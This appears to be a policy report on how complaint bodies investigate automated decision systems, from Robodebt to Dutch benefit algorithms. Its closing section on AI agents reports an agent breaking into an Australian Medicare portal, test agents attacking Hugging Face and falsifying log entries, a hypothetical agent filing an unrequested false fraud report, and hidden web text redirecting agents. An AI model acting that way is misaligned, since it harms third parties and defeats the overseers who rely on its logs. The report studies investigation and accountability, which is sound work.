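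A rule that looks harmless can still go wrong for people its drafters did not think of. Suppose the ombudsperson in Ms Dunne's case asks the benefit office to run four invented claimants through a test copy of its program for May. The limit is 1,200 euros a month.

| Claimant's pay | Usual monthly earnings | Counted in May | Under the statute | The system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 euros once a month | 1,100 | 1,100 | Entitled | Pays |
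| 900 euros every four weeks, on 2 and 30 May | 975 | 1,800 | Entitled | Stops |
| 250 euros a week, with five paydays in May | 1,083 | 1,250 | Entitled | Stops |
| 1,150 euros every four weeks, with one payday in May | 1,246 | 1,150 | Not entitled | Pays |

Ms Dunne's complaint revealed only the fault in the second row. The test shows that some weekly-paid workers would also lose the benefit in the four or five months a year that have five paydays. It also shows that the program pays some people who earn too much, which gives the benefit office its own reason to correct the rule.

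Complaint bodies seem to rarely test automated systems with invented cases, which can isolate a single cause. The Garante came close when it searched Foodinho's live platform, but those searches used real data, which shows what happened to riders.

Analysing a system's results takes a statistician more than a programmer. The Taxpayer Advocate needed records of what happened to the tax returns that the filters stopped, and New York's financial regulator needed the bank's data on Apple Card applicants. Investigating a machine-learning model takes more expertise, because investigators may have to rerun it with one fact changed, compare its errors across groups and judge the developers' own tests. Xenidis suggests questions for equality bodies to ask, including which measure of fairness the developers used, what threshold they set and how they defined each group, but a lawyer may struggle to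 judge the answers.

Comparing results by ethnicity also requires data on ethnicity, whose use the GDPR restricts. The AI Act, as it stood in December 2025, let developers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, but Xenidis thought it unclear whether equality bodies could rely on the same exception. The 2024 directive's recitals call for national safeguards where an equality body needs sensitive data, so the EU's legislators evidently expected some of these bodies to use it.

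### Staff and money

Few published figures show how many technical specialists these offices employ, so their capacity has to be inferred from budgets and past work. The Dutch data protection authority is the best documented. Its algorithms unit, set up in January 2023, had a budget of 1 million euros in 2023, 2 million in 2024 and 3 million in 2025. The government planned 3.6 million a year from 2026, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). The 2026 budget would pay for about 30 people if each cost 120,000 euros a year with overheads.

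This unit reports on risks, coordinates the work of regulators and develops shared guidance. It does not investigate complaints, and other staff at the authority enforce the GDPR. The government decided against a separate complaints desk for algorithms, partly because experts feared a "desk jungle" and partly because people often cannot tell whether an algorithm caused their problem. Instead, the unit was to map the existing desks and check whether people could find them.

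The unit's sixth report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), covers recruitment, where employers and applicants use much more AI than before. It may help an equality body decide which employers to look at, but it cannot explain why a filter rejected Ms Varga.

The 3.6 million euros is about 7% of the 49.3 million that the state budget planned for the whole Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, in 2026. A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services had recommended at least 100 million a year, according to an appeal for more money published by PrivacyWeb, a Dutch site on privacy law. The authority lists its budget as a limiting factor in its priorities for 2026 to 2028.

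In *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens*, interior minister Rijkaart (2025) summarised for parliament an independent evaluation of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The evaluators found the Institute's budget sufficient between 2017 and 2022, but thought that high staff turnover made it vulnerable. It issued only about 150 rulings a year and regularly missed its target times. Turnover is a particular problem for technical work, because an employee who learned about face detection in the Proctorio case may have left before the next such case. The Institute also worries that new tasks without funding would leave it less free to set its own priorities.

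Equality bodies often struggle to get information before a shortage of engineers becomes a problem. Drawing on interviews in Belgium, Finland and Portugal, Xenidis reports that they often learn of possible cases from journalists, specialist campaign groups or informal contacts. Public authorities sometimes don't answer their questions when no law requires it. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman is in a better position because it can send public administrations mandatory requests.

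Ombudsperson offices mostly employ generalists. The European Ombudsman has about 75 staff for all its work. The NSW Ombudsman needed university researchers to list the state's automated systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not test the clinical accuracy of the aged care tool.

### What the 2024 directives require

Article 4 of Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499 requires each member state to give its equality body the human, technical and financial resources to perform all its tasks effectively. The sister directive on sex discrimination at work contains the same duty. Neither sets a minimum budget or number of staff.

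Recital 22 more specifically calls for resources that let equality bodies assess whether automated systems comply with discrimination law, and for stable funding over several years that can cover unexpected needs, such as a jump in complaints. Recitals explain a directive but do not create duties by themselves, so a government could argue that an equality body with no technical staff satisfies Article 4. The equality body could reply that it must be able to hold inquiries, and that it cannot investigate a hiring algorithm that nobody on its staff understands.

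The 22 countries that had not reported full compliance by the June 2026 deadline include Belgium, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Portugal, according to the European Commission. Only Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden did not receive a warning letter. The 22 countries had two months to reply. After that, the Commission may issue a reasoned opinion, a formal statement that it considers a country in breach. ENIL notes that most such disputes end before they reach the Court of Justice.

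This list is a poor measure of capacity. France is on it, although the Défenseur des droits was already ruling on Meta's algorithm in 2025. A country can also report a complete new law and then underfund the body it describes.

Better evidence on equality bodies' resources will take years to collect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026) sets out the data that states must submit, including each body's annual budget and number of employees. The bodies will also rate their own resources from "good" to "highly constrained", with a separate rating for assessing automated systems. The first data are due by 19 June 2031, five years after the deadline for the directives. Until then, outsiders can use the budget and staff figures that equality bodies must publish every year. Members of the European Parliament can also press the Commission on the subject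 at an annual discussion, to which they may invite it under the sister directive, according to the European Parliament's *Union of equality*.

### Borrowing expertise

A complaint body can hire an expert for a single case, as Vienna's Administrative Court did to find out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. This suits an office that deals with a complicated model once every few years. The office still needs a little technical knowledge of its own to write the expert's instructions and notice if the answer doesn't address the question.

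Audits that an authority commissions cost the complaint body less, because it only has to ask for them. The Dutch government has considered regular audits of public algorithms, perhaps every year. An authority that pays for an audit usually also chooses its questions, so an investigator should ask for both the auditor's instructions and the result. In the Proctorio case, VU Amsterdam based its defence on statistics from one of its own professors, and critics objected to that source.

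University researchers can examine a system in more depth. Researchers studied a prototype that Austria's public employment service, AMS, had developed to predict jobseekers' prospects. According to Xenidis, they showed that it discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others. However, academics choose their own subjects, so complainants can't rely on them to study a particular system.

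The AI Act adds a Scientific Panel, a shared pool of experts selected by the European Commission. Market surveillance authorities can ask the panel for support. Equality bodies have no such right and would probably have to go through one of those authorities. Much of the panel's work concerns general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots, so it may have little time for a case about a municipal benefit program.

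Joint work between authorities is probably the most promising route, because a data protection authority can inspect databases while an equality body knows discrimination law. If the Dutch National Ombudsman and data protection authority had worked together on the childcare affair in 2017, the Ombudsman's questions about the harsh treatment of parents might have led sooner to questions about how the tax authority selected them.

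Article 14 of the Council of the European Union's directive requires equality bodies to have ways to cooperate with other public and private organisations. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties has held regular talks with seven Dutch regulators of digital matters, including the data protection authority, the equality body and the central bank. A paper by the data protection authority, published by the Eerste Kamer in February 2025, also lists audit offices, ombudspersons and the media among the independent outside checks on government algorithms. However, some of the institutions Xenidis interviewed expected significant difficulties with cooperation under the AI Act, because authorities still have to develop working methods and channels of communication.

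### Guidance for agencies

A complaint body can also reduce its own workload by telling agencies what to prepare before anyone complains, since investigators would find most of the evidence already on file at agencies that followed the advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman updated its guide in 2025 with the information commissioner's office and the Attorney-General's Department. The guide advises agencies to involve IT staff, lawyers, policy experts and programme managers from the start, and to be able to explain decisions to an outside oversight body. Agencies should also have a way to find and correct errors, planned in advance if a decision could seriously harm someone. They remain responsible for all of this when they hire a contractor.

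The federal government encourages its agencies to apply the guide but does not require it, according to the Australian Government Architecture, an official catalogue of digital standards. The first edition dates from February 2007, nine years before Robodebt, so the officials who built that scheme had good advice available. None of the 23 agencies in the information commissioner's review had published its own policy on automated decisions.

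Two later steps may work better. Since at least March 2026, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel has been referring officials who commission new laws to the guide and to a specialist section of the Attorney-General's Department. This can catch problems before Parliament votes. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, from 10 December 2026 any organisation covered by Australia's privacy law will have to say in its privacy policy if it uses software to make, or largely determine, decisions that significantly affect people. Because this is a legal duty, agencies will find it harder to overlook than advice.

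### Engineers or lawyers

Most of the published cases suggest hiring lawyers first. A careful reader with the statute and the right documents, but no source code, could have found the unlawful payment cancellations, the averaging in Robodebt, the missing legal basis for Finland's automated tax decisions and the lack of human override in aged care.

However, these cases are not a fair sample, because offices staffed by lawyers tend to find legal faults and a written rule is easier to read than a learned model. When the evidence was technical, bodies without technical means had to trust what others told them. The Netherlands Institute accepted the dating app Breeze's account of its own algorithm without testing it, and accepted VU Amsterdam's statistics over the objections of Pocornie's supporters. It may have been right both times, but it had little way to check. It is unknown how many similar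 faults other offices have missed.

Offices also differ in how many engineers they need. An ombudsperson who mainly handles benefits and taxes could probably manage with one or two people who can read a database query, design test cases and instruct an outside expert. A data protection authority that investigates delivery platforms and credit agencies needs a larger team, because those companies bring their own experts. Equality bodies will need statisticians more often as employers adopt machine-learning models.

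Technical staff would not have saved the Robodebt investigation of 2017, because the Ombudsman's team already understood how averaging worked.

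## What complainants and others affected get

The remedies in Ms Dunne's case would help her, the others whom the rule has already cut off, and future claimants. Future claimants can also gain from a pause while the office corrects the rule, or from a new law.

The table sorts the main cases so far in this way. A dash means that no remedy is known.

| Case | The complainants | Others already affected | Future users | Binding? Followed? |
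|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2017 report | — | Review of some recovery fees | Clearer letters | No. The department accepted the recommendations but kept averaging income |
| Dutch childcare benefit, 2017 report | Apology and compensation recommended for 232 families | — | — | No. Compensation in the wider affair was still under way in 2023 |
| Finnish tax decisions | — | — | A law on automated decisions | No, but parliament passed the law |
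| Exam software at VU Amsterdam | Apology for the handling of the complaint | — | — | No, but the university apologised |
| Meta's job advertisements | — | — | Call to correct the algorithm | No. Meta rejected the French decision |
| Svea Ekonomi's credit scores | — | — | Ban on the scoring method | Yes, with a fine if the company disobeyed |
| Dun & Bradstreet's credit score | Order to explain the score | — | EU-wide ruling on explanations | Yes, but the company resisted for years |
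| Foodinho's riders | — | — | Orders to change the algorithms | Yes, but the company broke the same rule again |
| Hamburg credit cards | — | — | Clearer refusals | Yes. The company accepted the fine |
| Evaluation of EU funding bids | — | — | Request for better records | No. The request dates from October 2026 |
| Australian payment cancellations | — | Back pay for 604 of 964 people by December 2025 | Pause; software to match the law | No. The agencies accepted the recommendations and have carried out some |
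| Australian aged care tool | — | — | Human override recommended | No. The department only "noted" it |

Future users benefit most, probably because changing a letter or a rule costs an authority less than finding and paying everyone it has wronged. Authorities did not always obey binding orders. In just one of these cases, a large group of people who had not complained got money while the complaint body was still investigating.

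### Paying back the cancelled benefits

The exception is the Targeted Compliance Framework, the Australian scheme under which a computer unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers. The department in charge, DEWR, began contacting them on 5 June 2025, two months before the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his finding. That December he published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), on how DEWR had treated them.

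DEWR traced the 964 people affected through its own records, so nobody had to complain. The records showed that 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up only about 16% of people using the job service. Almost a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. Many of them were therefore unlikely to answer an official letter about something that happened years earlier.

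Social security law limits how far back an agency can pay arrears. DEWR therefore used a discretionary scheme called Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration (CDDA), which covers losses caused by an agency's own poor administration. Under DEWR's staff instructions, *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration under section 42AF(2)(d)*, reviewers had to accept that there had been an administrative fault and ask whether an official using the discretion properly would probably have continued the payment. Illness, violence, unsafe housing, grief and paid work all counted, even if the agencies had learned of them only later. Anyone who met this test got four weeks' benefit at their previous daily rate.

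The results, as of 1 December 2025, were as follows:

- Reviewers recommended payment for 603 people from the records alone.
- They invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did so, and 37 of those succeeded.
- A second look at the department's own records added another 11.
- That left 313 people, almost a third of the total, with nothing.

The 651 recommendations totalled 936,124.80 Australian dollars, or about 1,438 dollars each. More than two thirds of the people who sent information succeeded. Those who sent nothing may have had weaker cases on average, but some had probably moved house or found the paperwork too daunting. The 11 late additions show that the first review had missed people whose evidence the department already held.

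### What the Ombudsman judged unfair

Anderson found the department's approach neither fair nor reasonable. He did not accept that a person's loss depended on what an official might have decided. Some people might have lost their payments anyway, he wrote, but the agencies had still cut them off unlawfully, which immediately affected their ability to buy necessities. DEWR answered that the CDDA scheme requires it to assess each person's actual loss. That is a fair reading of the scheme, but it disadvantages the people harmed, because officials did not exercise their discretion at the time and so did not record the relevant facts.

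He also objected to the burden on job seekers, who had to produce information up to three years old to correct an error that was not theirs. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. By December 2025 the department had received no such claims. Some of the 964 very likely had extra costs after losing a month's income, so the extra step probably put people off.

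The letters made matters worse because they gave people little basis for judging whether their compensation was right. The first did not explain when or why the agencies had cancelled a person's payment. The last told those who were successful that they would get compensation, but left the amount to a later message from Services Australia.

DEWR stopped the cancellations in July 2024 but did not announce this publicly until 26 February 2025. Earlier that month, Services Australia had warned a job seeker in writing that missing another requirement could end their payment, although this was no longer possible.

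During the investigation, DEWR asked Anderson's office to comment on its draft strategy and letters. The office gave general comments but refused to endorse them. Refusing was a sensible precaution, because ministers and officials had used the office's 2017 report on Robodebt as an endorsement.

The report's main recommendation on compensation is that DEWR should explain the error and the outcome in plain language, count non-economic losses as well as lost money, consider all the available information, and help people describe their losses before it decides. Anderson did not recommend paying all 964 people, so someone who never answers could still get nothing.

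### Earlier decisions and the agencies' replies

Anderson also examined decisions made before the cancellations. Private job agencies, known as providers, decide whether someone has missed a task without a valid reason. Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported among people in the penalty zone and rejected 27% of them. Between July and September 2024 it also assessed 3,820 job seekers at risk of entering that zone, and found 51% unable to meet the requirements providers had set. Some of the 964 might therefore have kept their payments if anyone had checked the earlier decisions more closely.

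Job seekers lodged 11,652 complaints about employment services between July 2022 and July 2024, nearly all about providers. DEWR could not tell Anderson how those complaints had ended, because its system had not stored the outcomes in a usable form. DEWR began recording outcomes in March 2025.

The report made eight recommendations, and DEWR accepted those that concerned it. Services Australia declined one, saying it was a policy matter for DEWR. That recommendation was to review the automatic suspension of payments in the penalty zone, ideally giving people five days to respond first. Suspensions affect far more people than the cancellations did. Providers suspended the payments of 734,220 people in 2023–24, although not all of them were in the penalty zone.

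### A second, larger round

DEWR is now compensating people for other kinds of cancellation it has since found faulty. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, one group lost their payments for refusing or leaving a job, in decisions that may have been made without proper discretion. Another lost them for not getting back in touch within four weeks, and an IT fault had generally cut these people off too early. Some of these decisions date back to December 2020. The number of people affected could be very large. Anderson's report cites a *Guardian* analysis that counted more than 300,000 unlawful cancellations.

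DEWR's *Principles of compensation* address several of his criticisms. Letters will give the date and reason for the cancellation, and people can claim extra losses on the same form. A written statement will usually be enough to recover the lost benefit and extra costs of up to 250 dollars. The department has also funded Economic Justice Australia, a legal aid network, to publicise the compensation.

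The new process is less generous in one respect. In 2025 reviewers went through every file, and more than nine in ten of the people they recommended for payment had done nothing to get it. DEWR now uses its data to identify people likely to qualify and emails them an invitation to apply. This is understandable with so many files, but people who ignore official emails will lose out.

The rules on non-financial loss are also narrower than Anderson wanted. He had mentioned stress and trauma, but DEWR's definition covers personal injury, including psychiatric illness, and damage to reputation. Stress, humiliation or anxiety counts only if it is connected with such an injury.

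Other agencies seem to use these schemes no better. In March 2026 Anderson reported that four agencies, including Services Australia and the Department of Finance, which issues the guidance on CDDA, had failed to correct large errors on their own initiative and had not offered an easy way to claim (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies*, 2026).

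### Robodebt: ten years to the last payment

The people affected by Robodebt got their money back through the courts and the government. The Ombudsman opened a new investigation into the scheme in February 2020. When the government announced in May that it would refund debts based on averaged income, the Ombudsman shifted to checking how the government carried out the refunds, according to a passage from the resulting report on the blog barnoldlaw (2021).

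The first class action was settled in November 2020. The government agreed to repay 751 million dollars in unlawful debts and add 112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Federal Court approved the deal in June 2021. The 112 million included legal costs, and the government also consented to court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Interest makes up for being without money, but not for years of worry over a debt that never existed.

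The royal commission's 2023 report revealed much that the courts had not considered in 2021. The claimants appealed against their own settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, described the payment in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* as compensation for the harm the scheme had caused.

The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's report for the news agency AAP, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Dividing the 475 million dollars equally among them would give each person 3,800 dollars, but Omni Bridgeway, which financed the case, is also involved in how the money is divided. Services Australia's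 *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) lists a further sum of up to 60 million dollars for running the payment scheme and up to 13.5 million for legal fees.

Suppose Mr Costa, from the earlier example, had paid his debt of 5,525 dollars in 2017. He would have become entitled to a refund in 2020 and might have received interest in 2022. His compensation would have come in 2026 at the earliest, ten years after the online system started. A class action can win far more money than an ombudsperson's recommendation, but it needs lawyers, a funder and a lot of time. This one also needed a royal commission to uncover the evidence.

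### The Netherlands: refunds without individual proof

The Dutch childcare benefits affair eventually involved tens of thousands of parents. The government was still processing their compensation in June 2023 (DutchNews.nl, 2023), almost six years after the National Ombudsman's report.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from home. It used an algorithm to choose whom to check for fraud, then sent inspectors to visit homes and question neighbours. Journalists showed in 2023 that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background. The algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, according to DUO, but it treated vocational students and students living with relatives as higher risks. The government accepted that this was indirect discrimination and apologised.

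In November 2024 the Dutch government decided to refund everyone whom DUO had fined and made to repay grants since 2012, about 10,000 people. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* put the cost at 61 million euros, an average of about 6,100 euros each. The education minister, Eppo Bruins, cited the childcare affair and did not want students to end up in a legal minefield, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024).

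DEWR asked whether each job seeker would have lost the payment anyway, whereas the Dutch government did not ask whether each student had really lived away from home. Some of the 10,000 students probably broke the rules and will get refunds anyway, but honest students don't have to prove where they lived in 2014. The Dutch approach seems better when the authority's own conduct has made the evidence unreliable, at least where the sums are modest.

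The ministry paid the first 200,000 euros to several dozen students in February 2025, as Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reported, and students were warned by letter that the rest could take years.

In 2026 the government added compensation for the discrimination itself. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that students can get up to 2,000 euros each and that the government has set aside 80 million euros. That would cover the maximum payment for 40,000 people, four times as many as are getting refunds. The compensation is for students who faced discriminatory checks between 2012 and 2023, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. Students whom inspectors visited but never fined may therefore get compensation too.

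### Why a fine pays the complainant nothing

A data protection authority's fine is a penalty, and the money goes to the state. The authority sets the amount by how serious the breach was and what will deter the company, so it may not match what anyone lost. If Foodinho's 5 million euro fine had been shared equally among more than 35,000 riders, each would have received less than 143 euros. That might be too much for a rider who lost no work and far too little for one whose account the system had blocked for a month.

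Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation from the organisation that broke the law, but they have to go to court and show that the breach caused them damage. For a refused credit card, the legal costs could easily exceed the award. An authority's finding helps because the claimant can use it as evidence and does not have to investigate the company alone.

Paying complainants out of fines would favour those who happened to complain over others with the same loss, and it might lead people to complain mainly for the money. Ordering the organisation to compensate everyone affected would be fairer, but the GDPR does not list this among the authorities' powers.

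Equality bodies can do more to help victims get compensation in countries where they may represent them or support them in court. A victim with this support can negotiate a settlement, which is quicker than a judgment. But the settlement normally covers only that person, and the company may settle partly to avoid a ruling on its system.

### Accepted is not the same as done

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office publishes unusually detailed figures on what agencies do with its recommendations.

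| Recommendations | Accepted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Made July 2019 to June 2021 | 73 of 77 | 32 fully, 35 partly, 6 not at all |
| Made July 2021 to October 2024 | 69 of 75 | See below |

The figures for the earlier period come from *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (Anderson, 2022). Agencies had at least partly implemented 92% of the recommendations they accepted, but had fully implemented only 44%.

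The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak* (2024) also has a headline figure of 92%, but here it is the share of recommendations that agencies accepted. The office was monitoring 153 recommendations and suggestions, some from before July 2021, and had found 24% fully implemented and 5% partly implemented. It was still assessing most of the other 71%, and agencies were still working on the rest.

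Neither set of figures covers the 2017 recommendations on Robodebt, which the office followed up separately. None of those recommendations required the department to stop averaging income, so the unlawful debts would have remained even if the department had carried out all of them.

The rates for the European Ombudsman and the Dutch equality body can't be compared directly with these, and neither measures how many people got their money or a new decision.

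Promised changes can take a long time to complete, as they have with the Targeted Compliance Framework. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, reported that by August 2026 the two agencies had agreed a protocol on who does what when the law changes, and that DEWR was training its staff every year. The government had also promised funding for human decision-makers wherever a payment is at stake. But the digital protections framework that Parliament had required in 2022 was still a draft. DEWR consulted the public on it in September 2026 and was still considering the replies when it restarted some of the cancellations on 26 October.

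## Complaints about AI agents that act on their own

The Australian employment department's own records listed the 964 people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled, so it could find them. There may be no such list when the harm comes from an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. An agent can therefore harm people who have never dealt with the company that runs it. None of the complaint bodies' findings described so far concerned an agent. The nearest cases are a small-claims ruling about an airline's chatbot and an agent's break-in at an Australian government website.

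A hypothetical case shows where an investigation gets harder. Mrs Haas lets a holiday flat through a booking site. A traveller cancels a stay and asks an AI agent to get the money back. The agent writes to the site several times without success, then reports the flat as a fraud without being asked. The site's software freezes Mrs Haas's payouts for three weeks. The email she receives mentions only "a report from a user".

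### Intake: when nobody tells the victim

Complaint bodies usually expect people to complain to the organisation responsible first, but Mrs Haas cannot do so because she knows only the booking site. She does not know who the traveller is, which company sells the agent or which developer made its model. All of them are private parties, so an ombudsperson for public authorities could not help.

Her best route is probably a complaint to the data protection authority. A false fraud report is inaccurate personal data, and the freeze may count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The authority could make the site disclose which account filed the report, then trace that account to the company behind the agent and ask for its records. Any of these companies may be in another country.

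In June 2026 an AI agent breached an Australian government system, and the government did not know for almost three months. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a Services Australia portal that published statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

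OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it only nine days after it arrived.

OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A company needs time to check its facts, but a two-line warning in August, naming the server and the date, would have let Services Australia search its logs a month earlier. The agency also lost time by not asking OpenAI for details until 22 September.

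The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal, which researchers used heavily, and moved the data to more secure systems.

### Who could take a complaint about the portal

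If a patient complained because she was worried about her medical records, the Commonwealth Ombudsman could examine whether Services Australia had secured the portal and handled the email properly, but OpenAI's conduct would be outside the Ombudsman's mandate.

The Australian information commissioner's office handles privacy complaints, but it would have little to investigate if the agent saw no personal data. A researcher who relied on the portal has a clearer loss, though their complaint would be about the government's decision to close it, which seems reasonable after a break-in.

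The government's inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures. The emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. An inquiry or a committee can get answers that a complaint body could not, but neither settles an individual's grievance.

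Even the government depended heavily on OpenAI's account. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI wrote that its review had found "no evidence" of access to patient-level records. Services Australia could check part of that against its server logs, which show what reached the server. To find out what the agent was trying to do, an investigator would need the agent's own log, which OpenAI holds. An Australian complaint body would probably struggle to force an American company to hand it over.

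### Evidence: the log and what surrounds it

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an investigator needs the agent's activity log, including the instructions it received, the pages it read, the reasoning it wrote out and the actions it took. The investigator also needs documentation of the system, including the exact model version and settings, and information about the tools the agent could use and how it got access to them.

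In Mrs Haas's case, the log could point to different people:

| What the log shows | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|
| The traveller told the agent to say the flat was a fraud | The traveller |
| The agent company's standing instructions told the agent to try every complaint channel | The agent company |
| A web page contained hidden text that redirected the agent | Whoever planted the text, and the agent company if its filters should have caught it |
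| None of these, and the agent chose to file the report | The model's developer, and the agent company that chose the model |

Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match how the model arrived at its action. An investigator should therefore treat a line such as "reporting fraud will get a faster reply" as a good clue and check it against the other evidence.

Logs may be deleted before anyone investigates a complaint. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved business customers choose to have nothing stored. Mrs Haas might spend 30 days waiting for the booking site to answer. Even the EU AI Act's six-month retention period for logs could run out before she had traced the agent company.

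### Test: replaying what the agent did

The ombudsperson in Ms Dunne's case could rely on a single rerun of the benefit program because it gives the same answer every time. An agent built on a language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may file a false fraud report on one run and write a polite reminder on the next.

Suppose the agent files a false report in 2% of runs. The agent company replays the traveller's request 20 times, sees no false report and tells the investigator that its product does not behave like this. The chance of a clean result in *n* runs is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

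- With 20 runs, it is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the replays show nothing about two times in three.
- With 149 runs, it is 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049, so the investigator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one false report.

If an investigator replays a case twenty times and the agent never misbehaves, that is weak evidence for the company. By the usual 95% standard, the agent could still misbehave in as many as 14% of runs. If it misbehaves once in a thousand runs, the investigator would need about 3,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. An agent with that fault rate would harm about a thousand people over a million requests.

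Investigators can check the log to see whether the agent filed the report about Mrs Haas. They can replay the case repeatedly to see how often the agent does such things, which helps them decide whether the company should have found the fault before launch. A company that tested a refund agent only 20 times before releasing it to the public was careless if it could easily have run 149 tests.

Replays can also help find the cause, but this takes many more runs. An investigator might suspect that the company's instruction to "try every channel" doubled the rate of false reports from 2% to 4%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 1,140 runs with the instruction and as many without it.

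To investigate a complaint about an AI agent, the investigator must be able to recreate the conditions in which the agent acted. This requires the same model version, settings and tools, and copies of the web pages as they were that day. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that developers set up secure programmes through which investigators can use the model itself.

### What access outside investigators got from OpenAI

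In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

| What METR had | What METR lacked |
|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
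| About 1,300 records of agents' runs, with their written reasoning | Any way to run the main model involved |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A mandate beyond seven agreed questions |
| Free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data | The final say on publishing non-public information |

METR could not replay the incident with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Withdrawing a dangerous model is sensible, but it also takes away the evidence. OpenAI encrypted the model and did not announce deleting it, so a copy presumably exists. A complaint body in a similar case could ask for supervised runs of the model in a sealed environment.

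The visits also show why an investigator should question the first set of records. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI shared 1,196 found through a broader search. The records were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of them, although METR found only small-scale tests of this.

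METR used AI agents to read most of the material because it was too long for people to read in the time available. These agents made errors and were sometimes too charitable in their readings. They also ran on a model that had taken part in the incident. A regulator investigating a fleet of agents would face the same problem, unlike an ombudsperson with one complaint and one log.

METR had no legal powers. It says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. It had earlier proposed much deeper access for such inquiries, including the ability to run all the models involved and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

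### Finding: the airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused, because another page on the same website ruled out applications after the journey.

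Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

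Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked to decide the case, and Air Canada did not explain it. Moffatt had no lawyer but had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. The airline's defence based on its contract terms failed because it did not submit them. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the fare of 380 dollars per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. The award was 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees, and Moffatt could enforce it through the court.

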